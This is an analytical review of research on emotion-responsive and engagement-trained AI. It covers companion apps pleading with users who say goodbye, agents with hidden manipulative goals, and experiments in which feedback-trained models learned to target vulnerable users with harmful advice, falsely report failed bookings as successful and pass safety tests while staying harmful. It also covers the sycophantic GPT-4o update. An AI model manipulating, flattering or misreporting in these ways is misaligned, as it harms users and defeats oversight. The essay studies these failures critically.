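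They also measured users' words rather than their feelings, using the same sort of word counting that predicted people's moods poorly in Carlier and colleagues' study. Someone whose feed has turned gloomy may write less cheerfully out of tact. The experiment shows that a feed can slightly change how people express themselves, but not that Facebook made anyone unhappy. The feed also wasn't responding to users' emotions.

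### Pleas at the moment of leaving

Tactics aimed at a single decision can have much larger effects. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when people say goodbye to companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. Across three collections of real conversations, users said goodbye instead of just closing the app in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and they were more likely to do so in longer ones.

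The researchers then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. Two coders classified 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or hinting at something they would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The coders found no such tactics in the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing.

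These farewells did not come from people trying to leave, though the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells". The source of the pleas is also unclear. Character.ai, for example, advertises millions of user-created characters, so some of the clinginess may come from a character's author. The audit does show that users of these apps are likely to get such replies, even after only four exchanges.

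To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie's reply depended on the participant's group, and participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table gives the averages from both experiments.

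| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

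According to the abstract, engagement rose by up to 14 times. The averages work out at about 16 times as many messages and six times as many seconds as in the neutral group, but these multiples are large mainly because that group did almost nothing. The most effective tactic kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

The comparison also slightly favors the tactics, because the neutral reply wished the user a calm and peaceful day, which closes the conversation, while "one more thing" suggests there is more to say. A reply that asked about tomorrow's weather might also have kept people talking for a while, but nobody tested one.

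Among people who kept talking after a manipulative reply, 75% said again that they were leaving and 43% were being polite, so much of the extra engagement was not enjoyment. One person told Jessie, "You can't stop me", which a dashboard would count as another message. Statistical analysis linked the "one more thing" reply to curiosity and the extra messages under every tactic to anger. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect, so the guilt-tripping replies apparently kept people talking without making them feel guilty.

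In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. People can be curious about what a chatbot was going to say without having a long relationship with it.

The last column of the table matters most to a subscription business. An app that tells users it exists only for them gains 26 seconds but makes many of them want to quit. The "one more thing" reply gains the most time and causes no measurable resentment. A company that tracks renewals as well as time spent would therefore tend to drop the needy pleas and keep the "one more thing" reply, which users are least likely to complain about. Participants were reporting their intentions about an imaginary app, though, so real cancellations might differ.

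None of this involved inferring users' emotions. A goodbye triggered the tactics, and everyone in a group received the same words. The invented assistant could plead with the user to stay without any idea of how the user feels.

### Agents with hidden goals

Longer conversations give software more opportunities to influence users. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an agent built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. Some agents had secret instructions to push a particular harmful option.

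In the financial problems, about 60% of the choices made with a manipulative agent shifted towards a harmful option. With the neutral agent, the share was 35.8% according to the abstract and 28.3% according to the results section, but the conclusion is the same with either figure. In the emotional problems, the share was about 42% with the manipulative agent and 13% with the neutral one. These rates are probably higher than they would be in real decisions, because participants were not risking their own money or friendships.

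One manipulative agent had a list of established psychological tactics, including guilt trips and false urgency, as well as the hidden goal. It did no better than the agent that had only the goal. Since a hidden goal can be enough to produce manipulation, an examiner who searches a company's instructions for manipulative techniques could miss it.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether matching helped. Every agent, including the neutral one, received the participant's personality scores, and both manipulative agents had instructions to reason about the participant's emotions. The experiment had no manipulative agent without this information for comparison.

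Persuasion may not require adapting to the user. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 persuaded people 66% of the time, compared with 45% for human persuaders. It seems to have done so by supplying plenty of information, without working out what the other person didn't know.

Evidence from real payments gives more support to the idea that choosing the right emotion works. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomised experiments with a debt collection firm, in which AI agents called borrowers without disclosing that they were AI. When the agents sounded positive towards borrowers who were slightly late and negative towards those who were repeatedly late, they collected 49% to 94% more than human employees. When told to use an unsuitable emotion, they did worse than the humans because they stuck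 to it rigidly.

So the emotion a system displays can matter a great deal. But the firm matched it to each borrower's repayment record, which it already had, rather than to the borrower's feelings. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, which covers 123,946 chatbot calls, similarly found no single best voice. Gentle and stern tones beat flirtatious ones overall, but the effects varied with the customer's gender and other factors. A company may get most of the benefit of adaptation from facts like repayment history and gender, without estimating anyone's mood.

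### Whether matching to an inferred emotion adds anything

The most direct test is *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset and each held four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received measures of how much their heart rate and pupil size varied while they listened and replied. Its instructions were to infer their state, choose a tone to suit it and never mention the signals. Participants were told about the sensing only after the first two conversations, one of which used the signals.

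In those first two conversations, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%). On a seven-point scale, they shifted an average of 0.57 points more with the signals than without, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 1.07.

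This result is weaker evidence for emotional matching than it appears, because the version of the chatbot without the signals also lacked the instructions to infer a user's state and adapt to it. In an earlier check on the design, judges saw emotional adaptation in 99.6% of comparisons when the chatbot had both the signals and the instructions, 15.1% when it had only the instructions, and 2.8% when it had only the signals. The combination clearly changed the replies, but Wei and colleagues say their results do not show that the chatbot was right about anyone's emotions.

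With the signals on, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with them off. Another explanation, then, is that the numbers and instructions may have made the chatbot assert more and ask less, and people found that more convincing. If so, random numbers would have worked as well as real heart rate readings.

A second experiment found almost no persuasive effect. In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues, 2025), a small humanoid robot talked to 42 students about sleep and caffeine. For one group, the robot detected the emotion in each answer and chose its next line from eight versions. For the other, it followed a neutral script. Students who talked to the adaptive robot did not agree with it more about sleep afterwards. Their agreement rose on one statement about caffeine. The paper calls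 this rise significant but reports a p-value of 0.158.

The adaptive robot did seem more empathetic, scoring 29.1 for emotional responsiveness against 22.3 for the neutral one. But the researchers dropped eight of its 27 conversations, five for technical faults and three because it had matched the student's emotions too poorly. This favoured the adaptive robot, and an evaluation of a real product would have to include such failures. The neutral robot also had its coloured eye lights switched off, so some of the apparent empathy may have come from the lights.

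Both experiments lack the comparison that would settle the matter. A company could supply it by dividing users at random into three groups:

1. The assistant doesn't adapt to emotion.
2. The assistant adapts to its estimate of the user's emotion.
3. The assistant adapts in the same way, but to the estimate for some other user.

Comparing the second group with the first shows whether emotional replies change what users do, and comparing it with the third shows whether matching those replies to the user matters. In a test of Wei and colleagues' chatbot, the third group would have received replies based on someone else's heartbeat.

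Research on other kinds of personalisation suggests that the benefit of tailoring messages to people could be modest. Wei and colleagues describe the evidence on political persuasion as mixed. GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, but other large studies found that tailored messages did little better than strong generic ones. They add that experiments on charitable giving, including *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), changed how much people trusted an agent without consistently changing their donations.

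In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals personalised to people's demographics raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals personalised for the wrong demographic did worse than generic ones in both. This is only an analogy, because moods change much faster than demographics, but it suggests that misreading someone can be worse than not trying to read them.

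### Covert influence in ordinary use

Most of these experiments paid people to have a particular conversation, which a product can't do. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot can try to persuade people only if the topic comes up naturally. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever they discussed it. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

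Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about payments of $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation shifted them by 21.

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such mentions. The rarity of these mentions explains only part of the chatbot's small effect. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing the intended argument by 51 percentage points, which implies an effect of about 0.068 standard deviations on those it reached (0.034 divided by 0.51, allowing for rounding). This is less than a fifth of the effect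 of the open conversation. The passages that named basic income were also short, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, but the number of messages they sent didn't measurably change.

This is fairly reassuring about covert argument, at least under instructions as restrained as these, but less so about the timed offer. The assistant doesn't need a natural opening to show an offer, because the company decides when offers appear. Accepting one takes a single tap, while changing one's mind about economic policy usually takes some thought. The chatbot also didn't try to pick moments when its users were sad.

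### Why weak estimates can still pay

The timed offer can make money even if the emotion estimates are poor and the effect of sadness is small. Take the earlier classifier, which flags 250,000 of the company's one million users, of whom only 28% are distressed. Suppose distressed users accept an offer 6% of the time and everybody else 4%. Among the 750,000 unflagged users, 4% are distressed, so the acceptance rates are:

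flagged: 0.28 × 6% + 0.72 × 4% = 4.56%

unflagged: 0.04 × 6% + 0.96 × 4% = 4.08%

The difference is less than half a percentage point. But if the company can make only 250,000 offers, perhaps because more would annoy people, it will sell about 11,400 upgrades if it makes them all to flagged users and about 10,200 if it makes them all to unflagged users. Choosing flagged users therefore produces about 1,200 more sales than choosing unflagged users, and about 900 more than choosing at random.

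Most people who receive the offer are not distressed, and neither are 7,200 of the 11,400 who accept it. Misjudging them costs the company almost nothing, so a classifier may still be useful to the company even if its accuracy is poor.

Tailoring a message is different, because a wrong guess can put people off. Suppose a consoling sales pitch raises acceptance by 2 percentage points among distressed users but lowers it by 1 point among others. If only 28% of flagged users are distressed, sending them all the pitch would change acceptance by 0.28 × 2 − 0.72 × 1, or −0.16 points. Weak estimates are therefore more useful for deciding when to sell than for deciding what to say.

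The company can also detect effects of this size much more easily than outside researchers can. A study would need about 28,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4.08% and 4.56%. The company has enough users for that, but most academic experiments are far smaller. An outside study with a few hundred participants may therefore find no effect even if the company has found one.

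The company doesn't have to know why flagged users buy more. Sadness may be affecting their judgement, or people who are awake at one in the morning may like the product more. It could find out by showing the offer immediately to a random half of the flagged users and the next morning to the other half. If the immediate group buys more, the timing is increasing sales. If those buyers also cancel more often in the first week, many of them probably wish they had waited.

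### Evidence that users benefit

Emotion-responsive systems can also leave people better off, though this evidence needs the same scrutiny. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a 14-day study in which 19 people used a companion called PAIR. Users described an event, and PAIR estimated their emotions, chose a way of helping and talked them through it. Over 1,093 sessions, people reported more pleasant feelings after the guided conversations than before, and less arousal when they had started out anxious. They also rated the conversations more helpful as the two weeks went on.

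Everyone in the study used PAIR, so we can't know how they would have felt without it. People often seek support when they feel especially bad, and many would have felt better half an hour later anyway. A fair test would give some participants an equally attentive companion that didn't estimate emotions.

Quan and colleagues report that how well participants felt PAIR understood them had little to do with how accurate its estimates were. Participants felt understood when it asked about their circumstances and acknowledged their feelings. A developer could make an assistant do both without inferring anything, which would be cheaper and raise fewer privacy concerns.

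Controlled trials of emotional support by AI are somewhat encouraging. Quan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of the trials followed people for eight weeks or less, so longer-term benefits may have gone undetected. Trials of more personalised and empathetic systems tended to find larger effects, though those systems may also have been better in other ways. Another meta-analysis found that conversational agents reduced symptoms but did not significantly improve overall wellbeing.

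Companies more often cite satisfaction. *Aura* (2026), a paper on adapting a model's replies to emotion, says that surveys of the research show consistent gains in satisfaction from emotionally adaptive agents. That is a benefit, since people generally prefer not to talk to something that ignores their distress. But on the financial problems in Sabour and colleagues' study, 87% of participants with the basic manipulative agent found it helpful, as did 79% of those whose agent also had the list of tactics. The neutral agent was rated helpful by more of its users, 97.5%, but a company that saw only the 87% would have little reason to suspect a problem.

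A better measure is whether users do what they came to do. To test the slower voice, the company could give it to a random half of the callers it thinks are panicking about a scam, and count how many in each half contact their bank within the hour. It should also check the callers it flagged by mistake, who may just find the slow speech irritating.

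## Tracing how training for engagement produces manipulation

The assistant could end up pleading with lonely users even if nobody at the company wanted it to. This can happen if the company rewards the assistant for minutes of use, pleading keeps some users longer than others, and the assistant can partly tell who those users are.

### When a plea pays

Suppose a user says good night, and the assistant can either end the chat kindly or plead with her to stay. A kind ending earns 2 further minutes from anyone. A plea earns 6 minutes from a distressed user but only 1 from anyone else, because most people find it irritating. Training pushes the assistant towards the action with the highest expected reward:

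E[R | a, x] = Σ P(s | x) × R(a, s)

Here a is the action, x is what the assistant can observe, s is the user's state (distressed or not), and R is the minutes earned. The sum runs over the possible states.

If the assistant knows nothing about the user, the chance that she is distressed is 10%, and a plea adds an average of 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 minutes. A kind ending adds 2 minutes, so the assistant ends every chat kindly.

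Suppose the system can also use the earlier classifier, which flags 250,000 of the one million users. Of those flagged, 28% are distressed, so a plea yields an average of 0.28 × 6 + 0.72 × 1, or 2.4 minutes. Among the rest, 4% are distressed, and a plea yields an average of only 1.2 minutes. The best policy is therefore to plead with flagged users and let everyone else leave.

The flagged users who aren't distressed leave a minute sooner than they would have without the plea. The company still gains, because the average time users stay after a goodbye rises from 2 minutes to 2.1. The plea increases the expected time whenever the chance of distress is above 20%. One slow message full of deletions can be enough, since it raised that chance to 25% in the first worked example. A perfect classifier would raise the average to 2.4 minutes, which gives the company a reason to keep improving its estimates.

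In reinforcement learning, a system tries varied replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that scored well. A language model doesn't need the classifier to adapt to a user's emotions, since its replies already depend on what the user wrote. If pleading after "never mind, it's fine" keeps users chatting longer than pleading after "great, thanks!", training will strengthen the first habit and weaken the second, even though the objective doesn't include distress.

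### Rewards that a system can influence

The assistant's behaviour can also affect whether the user is distressed the next night, which the example has so far left out. Suppose the assistant always recognises distress, and a distressed user has a 50% chance of being distressed again the next night after a kind ending, but 70% after a plea. Her bad nights are worth 6 minutes and her good nights 2, so the next night is worth 4 minutes on average after a kind ending and 4.8 after a plea. If the objective counts the next night's minutes, it rewards the assistant for making her more likely to be distressed.

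*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls this kind of effect "auto-induced distributional shift", meaning a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A content recommender's decisions affect the data it receives next, because what people see can change their tastes or drive them away. Machine learning usually assumes that an algorithm's decisions have no such effect. A recommender can raise its score by serving its users better, or by ending up with users who are easier to score well on.

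Whether a system exploits this depends partly on how it learns. In a toy model of content recommendation, Krueger and colleagues found that strong meta-learners, systems that learn how to learn, improved their performance by shifting their users. The incentive already existed, and changing the algorithm revealed it. The researchers also built small tests for this behaviour. Meta-learning and Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, both sometimes failed these tests but passed with a mitigation the researchers proposed.

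Evans and Kasirzadeh called a related problem "user tampering". In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), they simulated a simple media recommender and showed that ordinary Q-learning could find a policy that changed the simulated users' preferences. They also argued that remedies for similar problems would not work for user tampering.

If a system can change what people want, it's no longer obvious which wants it should try to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) formalises this problem. The standard mathematical model of a decision-making system has one fixed reward function, R(s, a, s′), which scores the move from one state to the next after an action. The paper uses a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ stands for what the person currently values. Because θ can change in response to what the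 system does, the same event can get different scores. A user who said at noon that she wants to be asleep by eleven would score the midnight plea badly, but at midnight she might score it well. The paper shows that when values can change in this way, existing training methods may systematically reward questionable influence.

This theory shows that an algorithm can exploit a way of influencing users if one exists. It gives little evidence of how strongly real people can be influenced, because in a simulation the researchers decide how easily users change.

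### The founding experiment

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model that had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the model, labelled the best-rated as thumbs up and the worst-rated as thumbs down, and trained the model on those labels.

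They used four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use | Support for giving in | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
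| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Trying it and enjoying it at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers, because the method finds new replies only through random variation and the best-rated replies often went directly against the model's safety training.

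At first, every simulated user was what the researchers call gameable, meaning that they could be led to give positive feedback by harmful means. It isn't realistic to assume that everyone in a therapy chat is like this, so the researchers then made only a small share of the simulated therapy users gameable. The model saw a short description of each user, which implied that gameable users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

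Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently earned the highest possible reward, and behaving well towards the other 98% didn't reduce it.

When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Such reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply. Still, the result is awkward for Noggle's view that a sincere adviser doesn't manipulate, since training on ratings can apparently produce a sincere-sounding justification along with the bad advice.

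The obvious safeguards worked poorly. The researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, and the therapy chatbot remained harmful. It did score better on standard safety tests, so the safeguard made the model look safer without making it much safer. (Those tests hardly register behaviour aimed at a few users, which makes rare targeting a problem for auditors.)

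They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the veto stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to nudge people away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user would eventually discover a missing ticket, but might never realise that the model had raised doubts about the weather because of a software error.

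The experiment used no human ratings, and the researchers admit that the scenario in which harmful choices turn out pleasantly is unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter if a small share of real users would reward harmful replies, which seems likely.

A bigger question is how easily the assistant could recognise those users. If only 2% of its users were distressed, only 7% of the users flagged by the earlier classifier would be distressed. A plea would then yield about 1.3 minutes, so the assistant would never choose it. The model in the experiment could target 2% of users because their descriptions made them identifiable. The researchers report that targeting still occurred when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible, but any description is a clearer signal than typing rhythm.

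### What later experiments changed

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of these scenarios with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In two of the scenarios, the model had to infer who was gameable from writing style alone. One model said "Go for it!" to a validation-seeking user who was thinking of smoking to stay thin, but it advised a cautious parent who was considering smoking for stress to talk to a healthcare provider. So a model can target users without a written profile of them. But half of the users were gameable, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can pick out a rare group from subtle cues.

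Larger models were less harmful in the therapy scenario (the rank correlation between size and harmful targeting was −0.84) but more harmful when giving general advice (0.81) or answering political questions (0.72). A company therefore can't assume that moving to a larger model will reduce or increase the harm.

The training method also affects whether manipulation emerges. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, the earlier experiment sampled 160 conversations in each round and trained on the ten best and ten worst, so a single reply with an unusually high rating could change the model. Their own method compared five replies to the same message, and could reinforce only what the model already said fairly often. They also found that safe replies could earn high ratings in the therapy scenario, and that the larger models tended to learn those. Training on ratings therefore doesn't always produce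 manipulation, but it is likely to when manipulative replies earn higher ratings than honest ones and the model produces them often enough for training to reinforce them.

Experiments on persuasion have found a similar effect without vulnerable users. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, rewarding them for how far they moved a simulated juror towards conviction. Against a stubborn juror, one model's average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 on a scale of 0 to 1, while invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts, but the reward did not depend on which method the model used. The trained models also got worse at recognising their own inventions as false, so some of the invented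 evidence was error rather than deceit.

El and Zou (2025) found in *Moloch's Bargain* that training models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users raised sales, votes and engagement, but also increased misrepresentation and disinformation. *EvoEmo* (2025), a study of price negotiation between language models, comes closest to the timed offer. According to its discussion, an agent optimised for its own payoff used emotion recognition mostly to find the best moment to apply pressure, and less to build rapport.

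All of these experiments used simulated people, but in *PRISM-X* (2026), simulated users were more flattering and more eager for a relationship from the start than human users. In conversations with humans, flattery from either the user or the model predicted more flattery from the other at the next turn, so the two could escalate together. When a simulated user became more flattering, the model pulled back. Simulations could therefore exaggerate how needy users are and miss how real conversations escalate.

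### Training on real users' reactions

Companies already train AI systems on how people respond to them. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a deployed video recommender that learns from user feedback and whose measures of success include time spent in the app. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training on the heart emoji that people could attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. The researchers chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week.

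Only about 0.1% of replies received a heart. The researchers trained a model to predict which ones would, and used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested the results on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A version with less weight on hearts received 9.7% more, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users are most likely to be emotionally involved.

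The most heavily trained version also started saying goodbye at odd moments, including to people who had typed gibberish. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. A reward that the researchers had linked to retention therefore produced a chatbot that ended conversations too early, the opposite of pleading with users to stay. To predict a product's behaviour, an examiner needs to know exactly what the company counted, not just that it trained for engagement.

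The reward could still benefit unhappy users. In one example from Han and colleagues, the higher-scoring reply to someone having a bad day added a list of places to get help. But the prediction model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals, which people seldom give a heart.

### Rewarding a better mood

Some researchers reward the emotion itself rather than emoji. For *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a team at Tencent trained a small model by having it talk to a simulated user with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulator explained how the user felt and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward for the whole conversation was the final score divided by 100. The model's score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the best commercial models, and it kept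 most of its ability in maths and programming.

The researchers' case for this is reasonable. Language models can solve equations but often fail to console a distressed friend, and the available collections of counselling transcripts are small and lead to stilted replies. A simulator can respond over several turns and include reasons for its responses, whereas a learned reward model is opaque and easy to exploit. The researchers also report that the simulator's scores agree well with established psychological questionnaires about relationships.

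They call the reward "verifiable", a term borrowed from maths, where software can check whether an answer is right. Here it means the score follows from stated reasoning about the simulated user. That doesn't show that a real person would feel better, or that feeling better at the end of a chat would be good for them.

The caller who has just sent money to a scammer asks whether she will get it back. A truthful answer is that she may not, and that she should ring her bank now. If that answer leaves her emotion score at 30 and "I'm sure it will all work out" raises it to 60, the reassurance earns twice the reward, and the conversation ends before she finds out what the delay in calling her bank cost her. A good simulator might mark down the empty reassurance, but nothing else in the reward checks whether the answer is true. The training instructions don't help, since they give the model the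 goal "to improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer".

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes how people may lose the pushback that therapists sometimes give, such as challenging a one-sided account or declining to endorse a habit that keeps someone distressed. Agreement is fairly harmless when a user is planning a party, but it can prolong the problem when she has come for support.

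Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) address some of this in *EIBench*, which scores changes in both the user's negative emotion and the relationship, and includes scenes in which the model has to hold a boundary under pressure. In those scenes, full marks require only that the user ends up less angry and still willing to talk, so pleasing them beyond that point adds nothing to the score. This is an improvement, but the score still depends only on emotion and relationship, so giving in would apparently earn the same marks if it calmed the user just as well. Most of the models they tested did well at support and rapport but struggled with boundaries.

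In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) combined a reward for the user's emotion after each reply with a reward for completing the user's task by the end of the conversation. Task success and users' sentiment improved overall, but the effect on the accuracy of the system's statements was mixed. This design seems better suited to an assistant, because a model that reports a failed booking as a success would lose the task reward.

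### Warmth, sadness and error

Making a model warmer can make it less truthful, even without any reward for engagement or mood. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models to imitate the rewrites. They then compared the original and warmer models on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

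The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. When the question included a statement that the user was sad, the gap grew to 11.9 points. Statements of anger or happiness did not significantly change it. When users stated a false belief, such as that the Earth is flat, the gap was 11 points.

The researchers tried to rule out other explanations. The warm models mostly did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and their shorter replies accounted for little of the gap in accuracy. Training three of the models on cold, direct rewrites of the same conversations left accuracy about the same or improved it. The warmth therefore probably caused the errors, although warm and cold replies may differ in other ways too.

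This matters for the slower voice and every other adaptation meant to comfort people. A company could train its assistant to sound kind, with no commercial motive and no rule telling it to mislead anyone, and the assistant could still give its worst answers to sad users. Ibrahim and colleagues expressed the user's sadness in a single added sentence, so their figure isn't an estimate for real conversations. But a company can easily run the same comparison on its own product by asking factual questions with and without that sentence.

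### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

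OpenAI's explanation resembles the experiments. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that users' feedback can favour agreeable replies. Several changes, including some to memory, were made together, and OpenAI called its account an early assessment, so we can't tell from this case how much the new reward contributed.

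Automated evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report employees' account of the trial. The winning version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. The reporters also write that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy before the release. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both could be true if the team never recorded its concern as a formal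 finding, but the problem looks better known in the newspaper's version.

Neither account suggests that the update singled out distressed users. It flattered everybody, which is probably why people complained within days. If it had flattered only one user in fifty, the complaints might have been too few to notice.

A model that people like is hard to give up. OpenAI then went back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also described as too sycophantic. In August it introduced GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users said they felt they had lost a friend. By October, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. When OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000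 people still used it every day, and reported that some were protesting. Their wishes deserve some weight, but they had formed those wishes partly through months of talking to GPT-4o, and Carroll's theory gives no simple answer about whose preferences to satisfy in that situation.

### Selection by A/B test

HH was trained with reinforcement learning, but the company chose it from several candidates by A/B testing, which gives different versions to randomly chosen users and compares the results. This kind of selection can produce manipulation by itself.

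Suppose a writer at the invented company drafts two goodbyes, one kind and one pleading, and the company tests both on all users. People stay an average of 1.5 minutes after the pleading goodbye and 2 minutes after the kind one. An analyst then breaks the results down by time of day. If 28% of the people using the app after midnight are distressed, late-night users as a whole stay an average of 2.4 minutes after the pleading goodbye and 2 minutes after the kind one, so the company adopts the pleading version for them. The company has now covertly adapted to users' emotions without an emotion classifier or machine learning, and possibly without anyone involved in the decision thinking about distress. If the time people stay has a standard deviation of 5 minutes, a test with about 2,500 late-night users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

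A/B testing and reinforcement learning leave different evidence. In an A/B test, employees write the plea, see the result and approve the release, so an examiner can ask for records of all three steps. Reinforcement learning can try thousands of phrasings that no employee reads, and the remaining records are the reward signals, their weights and the conversations used for training.

Since the rollback, OpenAI has said it will block a release over problems with the model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. This rule is sensible because the testers had noticed a problem that the A/B tests had not detected. It will be hardest to follow when the rejected version is the one that makes users return more often.

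### Changing what the company rewards

One remedy is to reward something closer to what users want in the long run. After the rollback, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* set out plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether this helps depends largely on how a company measures long-term satisfaction. Subscription renewals are a long-term measure, but users who have become dependent also renew. The two-night example also shows that optimizing over a longer period can make the problem worse if the company still measures success by minutes of use.

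It would be better to train on what users say, before and after, about how they want to spend their time. A low response rate needn't prevent a large company from doing this, because Meta built a working reward from heart reactions on just 0.1% of messages. However, the people who reply may be unrepresentative.

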